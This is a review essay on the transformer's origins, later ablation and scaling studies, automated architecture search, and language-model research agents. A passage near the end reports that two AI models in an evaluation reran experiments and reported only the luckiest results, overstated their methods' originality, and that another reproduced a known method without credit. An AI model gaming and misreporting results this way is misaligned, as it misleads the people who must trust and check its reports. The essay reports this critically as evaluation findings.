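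Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge that earlier systems, including fast weights, also generated weights during use. They argue that the transformer was new because it combined three properties: the network processes all tokens in parallel, the tokens influence one another, and some of the weights depend on the input. But the intra-sentence attention that Parikh and colleagues published in 2016, a year before the transformer, already had all three, though only in one optional layer of a small model.

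Their other claim, that the transformer is a new paradigm in a "limited but substantive Kuhnian sense", is better supported. One of the things the historian of science Thomas Kuhn meant by the word was an example so successful that a research community organises its work around it, but that still leaves the community many problems to solve. The transformer clearly became such an example. Nobody could have known this in June 2017, when even some specialists ignored the paper, because it depended on what other people later did with the design. A recombination of known parts can become a paradigm in this sense, as can a conceptual leap.

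## What later experiments showed about which parts mattered, 2018–2026

The 2017 experiments did not show how much of the transformer's improvement came from self-attention and how much from the parts around it. Other researchers soon began to test this by moving those parts into older designs, removing them one at a time, or replacing attention with something that needed less computation.

### Recurrent translators with the transformer's other parts

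In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) upgraded Google's 2016 recurrent translation system. Their model, RNMT+, still consists of LSTM layers but, like the transformer, has layer normalisation, several attention heads, label smoothing and a learning rate that rises before it falls. Every encoder layer also processes text in both directions. The team, which included Llion Jones and Niki Parmar from the transformer project, retrained the competing designs on the same data with the same software, but took the 2016 system's scores from its paper.

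| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system | 24.67 | 38.95 |
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 |

A recurrent model had overtaken the transformer within a year. Its lead was small, and Chen and colleagues based their error margins on successive evaluations of one run, not on repeated runs, so the result is weak evidence that LSTMs were better. But RNMT+ scored 3.8 points higher than the 2016 system on English–German without any self-attention, so self-attention was not the only way to reach such scores.

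In *How Much Attention Do You Need?* (2018), Domhan, at Amazon, made the same change in smaller steps, starting with an LSTM translator and adding the transformer's parts until the recurrence was the only difference. The table gives average BLEU over three runs on a 2017 English–German test.

| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| LSTM translator | 23.8 |
| + several attention heads | 24.4 |
| + positional encodings | 24.1 |
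| + layer normalisation | 24.0 |
| + attention to the encoder in every decoder layer | 25.5 |
| + feed-forward networks throughout | 26.7 |
| Transformer | 27.6 |

About three-quarters of the difference disappeared before Domhan added self-attention. The two largest gains came from parts that ConvS2S and the models of Shazeer and colleagues already had. Self-attention added the last 0.9 points here, 0.7 on Latvian–English, and 0.3 on a small collection of translated talks. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which Domhan added the parts.

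Self-attention also mattered more in the encoder than in the decoder. A transformer with LSTM layers in place of the decoder's self-attention scored 27.4, and one with convolutions there scored 27.6, the same as the full model. The same replacements in the encoder gave 27.2 and 26.6. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on English–French, where a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 and a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. These results don't carry over easily to current language models, most of which have no separate encoder. Their decoder has to process the input as well as generate the output, and Domhan's experiments suggest that self-attention is useful for processing the input.

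### Why attention needs the rest of the layer

Attention in a deep stack does not work without some of the other parts. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) analysed a network made only of self-attention layers. Each layer replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, which brings them closer together. For example, if two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each average puts 70 per cent of the weight on the token's own value, one layer turns them into 3 and 7, and a second into 4.2 and 5.8.

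Real attention collapses faster, because its weights also become more even as the vectors become more alike. Dong and colleagues proved that if the learned weights are not too large, the distance r between the tokens' vectors and a common vector shrinks over successive layers roughly as

r → r³ → r⁹ → r²⁷

If we ignore constant factors, a distance of 0.1 falls to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. Every token soon has nearly the same vector, so the network can no longer distinguish "bank" from "river".

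Residual connections can prevent this because they add each vector's original values to the averaged ones. In the example, this gives 3 and 17, which are further apart than before. Feed-forward networks slow the collapse, but layer normalisation has no effect on it, and multiple heads do not stop it. Layer normalisation is evidently needed for another reason, since both RNMT+ and the big transformer became unstable in training when Chen and colleagues removed it.

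Experiments on images gave similar results. Vision transformers treat small patches of a picture as tokens. In *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021) replaced the attention in these models with pooling, which averages each patch with its neighbours and has no learned weights. Their pooling model with 56 million parameters classified 82.1 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 81.8 per cent for a well-tuned vision transformer with 86 million. They then changed a smaller pooling model one part at a time.

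| Change to the small pooling model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2 |
| Random, fixed mixing instead of pooling | 75.8 |
| No mixing within layers | 74.3 |
| No normalisation | 46.1 |
| No feed-forward networks | 5.7 |
| No residual connections | 0.1 |

With 1,000 possible answers, 0.1 per cent is no better than guessing. Some of these contrasts are exaggerated. Removing the feed-forward networks also removed four-fifths of the parameters, and some of the failed models might have worked with a different training procedure. Even the model with "no mixing" merged neighbouring patches between its four stages. Attention was still useful. Putting it in the last two stages raised the small model's accuracy from 77.2 to 81.0 per cent, though it also added about 40 per cent more parameters.

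### Replacing self-attention in language models

Naming one object in a picture requires less exact use of context than writing a sentence, and Yu and colleagues left language for later work. Two years earlier, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, had already removed self-attention from a translation model, though they kept the attention between decoder and encoder. In their dynamic convolution, the vector x_t of each token determines the weights on a window of nearby positions:

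weights_t = softmax(W x_t)

W is a learned matrix. The weights depend on x_t alone, so the weights for "bank" can favor the position four places later, but they are the same whether or not "river" is there. The windows range from 3 positions in the lowest layer to 31 in the highest.

This model scored 29.7 BLEU on English–German, 0.4 above the best published transformer, and matched it on English–French at 43.2. As a language model on separate news sentences, it had a perplexity of 26.67, against 26.73 for self-attention. A simpler version that used the same weights for every token came within 0.3 BLEU of self-attention on the development set.

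Wu, Fan and colleagues also restricted an ordinary transformer to windows of similar size, and its score stayed at 26.9. So direct connections between distant words, a main argument for self-attention in 2017, made no measurable difference to the translation of single sentences. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) had already cast doubt on how well self-attention handles distant words. But most of these tests used isolated sentences, and the longest texts were news articles cut to 400 tokens. A current language model may have to find one name tens of thousands of tokens back, which it cannot do directly with a short window.

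Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two Chinese hybrid models from 2025 that Raschka described in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, use a gated form of the delta rule in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Only a quarter of the layers therefore have to store keys and values for every token. The developers may have kept some full attention because of the weakness that Irie and Gershman describe in purely linear models.

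### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

The translation experiments compared models at roughly one scale, and a comparison at one scale may not hold at another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and recorded the lowest loss it reached with each amount of compute. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. They estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text, and fitted the rest with a power law:

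loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute in FLOPs, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because α is an exponent, halving the part of the loss above 1.9 takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. To reach a loss of 5.3, a perplexity of about 200, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 4.4, a perplexity of about 81, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute typical of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

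Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a statistical model to published results from about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that study attributes a factor of 60 to the change from LSTMs to transformers, which is close to 77. But the study's main model assumes that progress is equally valuable at every scale, and versions that let the exponents vary predicted the data about as well. The published results were too noisy to settle whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale, and controlled experiments are better evidence for that.

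The figure of 77 is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had less than half as many parameters as the base model of 2017, and small errors in the exponents lead to large errors when the curves are extended. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the innovations they considered, including the transformer, had made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. When they raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter, with the curves fixed at a small scale, this estimate ranged from 485 to about 36,000.

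The LSTM also had some handicaps. It had only one layer, though a two-layer version did worse. Its training signal went back through 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each passage.

### What a small test would have shown

Suppose a team in 2017 had compared the transformer and the LSTM only at a loss of 5.3. A modern transformer reaches that loss with about 10^15 FLOPs, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used for the base transformer. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with sine-wave positions and other early features. According to their fitted curves, the retro transformer needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one to reach that loss, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. Individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9 times. At that loss, the early transformer was therefore between two and six times as efficient as the LSTM.

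Such a test would have favoured the right design but greatly understated the eventual gain. Poor training choices can also easily erase a factor of two. In a small modern transformer, placing normalisation after each component, as in the 2017 design, rather than before it increased the compute needed by 87 per cent. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent increased it by 67 per cent. A researcher who made one of these choices might have seen little reason to try a larger model. Even with good training, a design whose advantage appeared only at large scale could fail a small test.

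Testing one part at a time can also overstate how much each part matters. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four features of the modern transformer separately, the losses multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four together produced a loss of only a factor of 1.33. Parts that developers have tuned to one another do worse in unfamiliar combinations. This may have inflated some of the losses in the experiments that removed parts from translation and image models.

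### Hardware and later research effort

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues' measurements support part of this argument in the transformer's case. RNMT+ needs slightly fewer operations than the big transformer for a pair of 50-token sentences, 28.1 billion against 31.2 billion. But each GPU processed 30 training examples per second with RNMT+ and 50 with the transformer, so the transformer performed nearly twice as many operations per second on the same chip. RNMT+ needed 32 GPUs to train in about the same time as the transformer did on 16.

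Existing software can also give one design an advantage over another. The standard GPU routines for convolutions worked poorly for the small shared filters of Wu, Fan and colleagues. On short texts, the team made the filters run faster by copying their weights into larger matrices and using ordinary matrix multiplication. They expected a purpose-built routine to be much faster still, but none had been written yet.

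Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap between the LSTM and the transformer in operations rather than hours, so the transformer's fit with hardware cannot explain it. The LSTM would probably have been further behind if they had measured hours. The fit was partly deliberate, since the inventors had designed the transformer to run fast on the chips they had.

A more serious concern is that researchers spent the following years improving transformers and largely stopped improving LSTMs. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for this kind of concentration in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted ten distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated the Gini coefficient of keyword use, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. After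 decades with little change, the coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years from 2017. AI's share of the papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent in the same period. Researchers have moved between AI, systems and theory about 919,000 times since 1990, and 54 per cent of those moves were into AI.

These figures show that computer science became more concentrated, but not that it neglected recurrent networks, because papers on LSTMs and transformers both count as AI. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) also points out that computing capacity, investment and commercial demand grew over the same years, so the transformer may not have caused the shift.

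If later effort did favour the transformer, it could have distorted the comparison by making the modern transformer much better than the 2017 one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a 2017-style "retro" transformer. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067, so eight years of changes to the transformer's layers explain little of the gap between the modern transformer and the LSTM.

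The other possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that the LSTM remained less developed than it could have been. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, excluded newer variants such as xLSTM, and acknowledged that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. RNMT+ shows how much skilled engineers could still improve a recurrent design. The factor of 77 therefore estimates the transformer's advantage over the LSTMs available in 2017, and it might be considerably smaller against a recurrent network that had been developed as intensively as the transformer since then.

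## Automated architecture search, 2015–2024

Before 2017, some researchers trying to improve recurrent networks had programs design them. In this method, called architecture search, people define a set of allowed designs (the search space), and a program picks designs from it, trains them, and uses their scores to decide what to try next. Google researchers ran large searches in 2015 and 2016, and in early 2017 published a systematic test of attention-based translation models. The translation study alone used enough computing time to train the base transformer hundreds of times. But none of these projects could have produced a transformer, because their search spaces did not contain one.

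### Searches for a better recurrent cell

The cell of a recurrent network is the function it applies at every token. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) searched for a better cell than the LSTM. Their program kept a list of the 100 best cells, which began with only the LSTM and a simpler relative, the GRU. It repeatedly picked a cell and changed it at random, for example by replacing an addition with a multiplication. Each new cell first had to read five letters and repeat them in order. About 1,000 of 10,000 cells passed, and the program trained these on arithmetic, artificial XML and Penn Treebank, using about 220 combinations of training settings for each.

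The best new cell got 92.1 per cent of the symbols right in the arithmetic task, and the LSTM got 89.2 per cent. A small change to the LSTM's starting values, recommended by other researchers in 2000, raised its score to 90.2. On Penn Treebank, a larger LSTM with dropout had a perplexity of 81, against 95 for the new cell. The three best cells all resembled the GRU. Jozefowicz and colleagues acknowledged that their search had stayed close to its starting points, and concluded that any much better architectures were "not trivial to find".

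In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a recurrent network, called the controller, to design new cells one choice at a time without starting from an existing cell. They trained a network with each new cell and rewarded the controller more for lower perplexity on held-out text. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards.

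Each cell is a tree of fifteen nodes. Eight combine the current token's vector with the previous state, and the other seven combine the results in pairs. Each node either adds or multiplies its inputs entry by entry and then applies one of four activation functions, so it has eight options. Fifteen nodes allow 8^15, or about 35 trillion, combinations. The ways of connecting an LSTM-style memory bring the total to about 6 × 10^16, of which the controller tried 15,000.

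The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, 3.6 below the previous record, and improved Google's 2016 English–German system by 0.5 BLEU. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 269,000 GPU-hours. In May 2017, while the transformer team was finishing its paper, Google's *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* presented the method to a wider audience.

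In both searches, a cell received only the current token and a fixed-size state. Attention uses the vectors of all earlier tokens, and no sequence of allowed changes could supply them. Linear attention can work as a recurrent cell, but its state is a matrix updated with an outer product. Both searches allowed only vectors as states and multiplied them entry by entry, so neither could have found even the fast-weight update of 1991.

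Zoph and Le's controller used attention when it designed networks for images, scoring each earlier layer with a formula much like Bahdanau's to decide which ones to connect. The networks it designed could not use this mechanism.

### What 250,000 GPU-hours could have bought

Britz and colleagues varied their recurrent translator by hand, one setting at a time, without a search program. Their best combined model, with four LSTM layers in both the encoder and decoder, scored 22.19 BLEU on the 2014 English–German test, compared with 24.61 for Google's 2016 system.

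"Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures" (2017) tested translation models with and without attention. Removing attention lowered the BLEU score on the validation sentences from 21.78 to between 10 and 12, about twice the loss from replacing the decoder's gated cell with a simple one. The paper did not test removing the recurrence, and none of its models let the words of a sentence attend to one another.

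At 96 GPU-hours for each base transformer, the study's 250,000 GPU-hours would have paid for about 2,600 runs:

250,000 / 96 ≈ 2,604

Britz and colleagues used older GPUs than Vaswani and colleagues, who assumed speeds of 9.5 trillion operations per second for their own and 2.8 or 3.7 trillion for the two types used in the earlier study. At those speeds, the earlier study's computing budget could have trained between about 770 and 1,000 base transformers. This one Google study of recurrent translation models therefore used about as much computing power as a substantial search for the architecture that replaced them would have needed.

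| Study | Allowed designs | Number tried | Best result | Was a transformer possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozefowicz and colleagues | Random changes to the LSTM and GRU | 10,000 cells | Slightly better than the GRU on some tasks | No, a cell could not look back at earlier tokens |
| Zoph and Le | About 6 × 10^16 recurrent cells | 15,000 cells | Perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank | No, for the same reason |
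| Britz and colleagues | Recurrent translators with one setting changed | Several hundred runs | 22.19 BLEU | No, attention only linked decoder to encoder |

These results are therefore some evidence that the people who defined the search spaces took recurrence for granted, but very weak evidence that automated search would not have found the transformer.

### Searches that began with the transformer

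After 2017, researchers put attention into the search space. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) defined about 7 × 10^115 possible translation models built from ready-made layers such as convolutions and self-attention, and deliberately included the transformer among them. The search program kept a population of 100 designs, copied a good one, changed the copy at random, trained it, and then removed a poor design.

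So and colleagues ran the search three times from the transformer and three times from random designs. The best designs from the searches that started with the transformer had an average perplexity of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the transformer itself. The searches that started from random designs found nothing as good as the transformer, even though they could use attention as a ready-made component, and their best designs averaged 5.23. Each search could use as much training as about 1,500 complete transformer runs, more than Britz and colleagues could have run on their chips.

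This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a simple search would have found the transformer in 2017. But it comes from only three searches with one method, and a random starting point is unrealistic because a program in 2017 could have started from the best published translation model.

A larger search, which started from the transformer and tried 15,000 designs, produced the Evolved Transformer. It has wide convolutions in the lower part of each block and keeps the upper part almost unchanged. At the base size it scored 28.2 BLEU, against 27.7 for the transformer, but the gain shrank to 0.2 at the largest size compared. The improvement was modest and came mostly from known parts. QANet, for example, had already combined convolutions with self-attention.

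David So and others later searched for a more efficient language model and found Primer (2021). This search also started from a transformer, but it could change the basic operations in the program as well as whole layers. Primer's main changes were to square the output of the activation function in the feed-forward network and to add a short convolution after the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values.

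AutoBERT-Zero (2021) came closer to building attention from scratch. It assembled the attention layers of a BERT-style model, a transformer that reads text in both directions, from operations such as matrix multiplication and softmax. But its goal was to find new forms of attention, so the kind of layer was decided before the search began.

### Starting from basic mathematics

The search in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) had far less to start with. It began with empty programs and filled them in using 65 mathematical operations of the kind students learn by the end of high school, and it had to discover both the network and the method of training it. Because the tasks were tiny, each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. At that rate, 10,000 cores could test 9 to 43 trillion programs in five days.

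With a restricted set of operations, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and the backpropagation used to train it. With the full set, it found an algorithm that told pairs of image classes apart with 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network. The algorithm added random noise to the image to get one vector, a, and subtracted the same noise to get another, b. It then computed

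o = a^T W b

where W is a learned matrix. This has the same form as the "general" attention score that Luong and colleagues used in 2015. In attention, however, the two vectors come from different words, and the score is only an intermediate step. Here both came from the same image, and o was the final answer.

The search therefore found a formula used in attention, but not attention itself. Its tasks also did not require attention, because each input was a single vector rather than a sequence. Real and colleagues acknowledged that their search space still had hidden biases. For example, without loops or function calls, the search had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

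The 2024 search space einspace uses larger building blocks, including matrix multiplication, softmax and learned linear transformations. A grammar determines how the program may combine them, much as the grammar of a language determines which sentences are possible. This space does contain self-attention. Suppose that X is a matrix with one row per token and that A, B and C are learned matrices. The program can make three copies of X and compute

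(XA)(XB)^T (XC)

This is linear self-attention. Adding a softmax after the first multiplication turns it into ordinary self-attention, except for the scaling. Attention takes only a few steps here, while it would take a long program in AutoML-Zero.

The original einspace worked on classification tasks and could not properly train a model to predict the next token, because it had no way to hide later tokens. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) fixed this by having the program track which numbers contain information from later tokens. During development, the search repeatedly found bugs that let a model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowered its training perplexity. A reviewer could easily have mistaken such a score for a breakthrough. The transformer team had to watch for a similar error,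 a faulty mask.

Woehrle and colleagues did not start from an existing design and tried 1,000 candidates in each search. All the designs they found mixed information between tokens with some form of self-attention, often without a softmax. On an easier set of six artificial tasks, the best design averaged 83.9 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for a transformer. On a harder set with less training data, it averaged 58.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for the transformer.

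This is the best example of a program reaching attention from elementary operations, but it is a weak one. As Woehrle and colleagues pointed out, convolution was the grammar's only alternative to attention for mixing information between tokens. They had also added entry-by-entry multiplication partly to allow more attention-like designs. Recurrence wasn't available in the main experiments, so they didn't test whether the search would favour attention over it. When the team added two ready-made recurrent operations, the best average on the easier tasks rose to 89.1 per cent.

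### What broader spaces and more computing power can fix

Woehrle and colleagues suggest that narrow search spaces kept automated search from discovering self-attention before people did. The record before 2017 supports this. Broadening the space could address the problem, but it also makes good designs much rarer. In AutoML-Zero, only about one random program in ten million could match a standard method for fitting a linear relationship, even after Real and colleagues had limited the operations and fixed the program's length. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. More computing power also helps, but people still have to choose building blocks large enough for the search to find useful designs. Einspace's designers already knew about the transformer, so their choice of blocks is weaker evidence of what a researcher would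 have chosen in 2016.

A search that relies on small tests can also favor the wrong designs. So and colleagues tried using less data and stopping training early, but found no small test that reliably predicted full translation quality. Searches that trained each design for 15,000 steps did slightly worse than searches that trained half as many designs for 30,000. Woehrle and colleagues' designs matched a GPT-2-style model on a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, with a perplexity of 6.11 against 6.14, but did much worse on a harder collection of children's stories, with 18.4 against 9.0. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale, so a small test would understate it.

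More computing power allows longer tests, but a search can also use it more selectively. David So and colleagues trained every design briefly and continued only with those that scored above the average of earlier designs. Their main search used 979 million training steps instead of the 3.6 billion needed to train every design for the maximum time. They accepted that this would discard some designs that improve late in training.

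Other methods have reduced the computation much further. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) cut the search for a recurrent cell to less than 16 hours on one GPU by letting candidate designs share trained weights, using less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours of Zoph and Le's method. According to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), the Evolved Transformer search cost up to $150,000, while a newer method could search for a similar model for about $1,250. These methods searched more efficiently but still among familiar layers, so a search for recurrent cells could find only recurrent cells.

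The hardest problem is that some changes help only in combination. Britz and colleagues found that adding ordinary residual connections to a four-layer decoder lowered its score from 22.4 to 17.5 BLEU. A program that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded residual connections, although later experiments showed that the transformer needs them. In an earlier version of *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So and colleagues tested each change by adding it alone to the transformer and by removing it from the finished design. No single change explained the gain. Some changes lowered quality on their own but saved parameters, which made room for an extra decoder block within the size limit.

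With 20 possible changes to a model, there are 20 ways to make one change, 190 ways to make two and 1,140 ways to make three. Britz and colleagues had enough compute to test every single change and every pair in training runs the size of the base transformer's, but not every group of three. Evolutionary search can test fewer combinations by keeping several imperfect designs and building on them. It works best when the intermediate designs perform well enough to be kept.

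The starting point could therefore have mattered more than the budget. Turning a recurrent translator into a transformer required many changes at once, including new layers, position information and a different training schedule. Starting from ConvS2S, a program would mainly have had to replace the convolutions with self-attention. The only starting points So and colleagues tested were the transformer and random designs. A search from ConvS2S, with self-attention among the allowed layers, would have been a much better test of what a program could have found in 2017.

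## Language models as architecture researchers, 2024–2026

An architecture search can only combine the parts people give it, but a language model can write any program. Since 2024, researchers have therefore built systems in which language models propose new architectures, write the code and interpret the results. Two of these systems, Genesys and ASI-ARCH, have trained about 2,800 designs between them. Both started from the transformer or its descendants and had a library of papers on how to improve them, so neither had to invent the transformer from the mechanisms known in 2017.

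### Genesys

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, a system for designing the block of code that a language model repeats in every layer. Genesys started from five designs: a GPT-style transformer and four newer alternatives, Mamba2, RWKV, RetNet and TTT. It could consult a library of 297 papers on language-model architecture and search the web.

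For each new design, a language model picks one or two earlier designs, usually ones that scored well, looks up related papers and writes a research proposal. In 75 per cent of cases it changes one unit of a design, such as the attention layer. In 20 per cent it merges units from two designs, and in 5 per cent it starts from scratch. A second model compares the proposal with earlier ones, scores it, and sends it back for revision until the score is high enough.

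Genesys then writes the code one unit at a time. After each unit, an ordinary program checks that the design runs, can learn, and does not use later tokens. A unit that passes stays fixed. If a design has ten units and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, writing all ten at once succeeds only 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10), so the model needs about nine attempts, or 93 units, on average. Checking each unit before going on reduces this to about 12.5 units. In a test on 100 proposals, Genesys produced valid code for 92 per cent, about 86 percentage points more than a model that wrote the whole program directly.

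Most designs were tested only in small models. The plan was to train about 1,000 designs with 14 million parameters and only five with 350 million. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one of the largest runs takes about 1,800 times as much compute as one of the smallest. A design that did better only at large scale would therefore have had little chance of reaching a large run.

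Over the first 300 designs, the population's average score rose by 4.1 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent without the library and 2.2 per cent without test results. Test results seem to have mattered more than papers. But the language models had presumably learned from many of the same papers in training, so they still had much of that knowledge without the library.

Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. The table compares the five best with the starting designs at 350 million parameters, by average accuracy on nine language tests. Random guessing scores 49.5 per cent.

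| Starting design | Accuracy (%) | New design | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 61.78 | Geogate | 61.81 |
| Mamba2 | 61.45 | HMamba | 60.61 |
| RWKV | 61.14 | HippoVQ | 59.80 |
| RetNet | 59.78 | SRN | 59.57 |
| TTT | 59.71 | VQH | 59.05 |

Cheng, Clark and Richardson automated the design and testing of architectures but did not find a better one. Their best new design, a transformer with a modified form of multi-head attention, beat the ordinary transformer by a negligible 0.03 points, and the other four scored below the ordinary transformer. They emphasise that their designs beat the starting ones on six of the nine tests, but this count uses whichever of the five new designs did best on each test. No single new design beat all the starting ones on more than three tests.

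### ASI-ARCH

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their system, ASI-ARCH, the narrower task of improving DeltaNet, a linear-attention model based on the delta rule. The system started with about 150 notes that the team had distilled from 100 papers. One agent proposed a design and wrote its code, a second trained it and fixed errors, and a third compared the results with those of related designs and recorded its conclusions. The notes most relevant to the design's weaknesses went into a later prompt.

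ASI-ARCH tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them passed its filters and beat DeltaNet. It tried about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat all the earlier models in the comparison, and then trained five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Britz and colleagues used in 2017, though on newer chips.

The best design averaged 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2. Xu and colleagues correctly describe its gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are small. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored only 50.46 in the same comparison, so differences of half a point may be mostly noise. The five new designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory. With equal training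 time, their lead would probably have been smaller.

A language model sorted the ideas in each design by origin, attributing 52 per cent to the papers, 38 per cent to earlier experiments and 10 per cent to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 7 per cent. These labels are rough, but they are consistent with the designs, which mostly combine gates and convolutions. Human researchers in this field work in much the same way. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that each published linear-attention design changes one or two choices.

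One of ASI-ARCH's filters could have discarded a design as good as the transformer. It rejects any design whose training loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, because such a low loss usually comes from a faulty mask. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a small transformer's loss of 4.4 is about 13 per cent below that of an LSTM trained with the same compute, so a similar search that started from an LSTM in 2017 might have rejected the transformer as a programming error. A safer way to detect a faulty mask is to change later tokens and see whether earlier outputs change. ASI-ARCH does this, but only for designs that have survived the first stage.

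### From new designs to whole research projects

Other systems try to automate research from the idea to the finished paper. The best known is The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its second version submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) found the system's automated reviewer about as accurate as human reviewers, at 69 per cent against their 66. Human reviewers set a low standard, however. When a major conference sent the same papers to two committees, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

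Epoch AI's InnovationEval is more relevant to the invention of the transformer, because it tests whether an agent can invent a method that people have already found but the agent has not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which further trains a language model by having it learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got a strong earlier method as a starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, but no internet access.

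Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown, and the gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and reported the luckiest ones, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also overstated the methods' usefulness and originality. If an automated researcher reports results this way, a person has to check every one, which removes much of the benefit of running many experiments.

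Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. An agent testing self-attention in 2017 could easily have given up too early in the same way, since the transformer needed the right optimiser and learning-rate schedule. InnovationEval has so far used only one target, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about machine-learning research in general.

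Kirgis and colleagues tested a less clearly defined kind of research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 to run the language model. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. A second model, given one of the questions, failed in similar ways.

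The agents' first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the poor results as evidence against the ideas, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that would hardly explain such low scores. If these agents are typical, coming up with the right idea may be less of an obstacle than testing it properly.

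### Choosing what to work on

Current models can design experiments well when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight machine-learning problems to 20 models and 24 human experts. Each participant described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent ran them for up to 40 hours on one GPU. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best expert with 2.3 times less compute, so it could match a 40-hour human result in about 17 hours. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.4. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that gave quick feedback and that a program could score.

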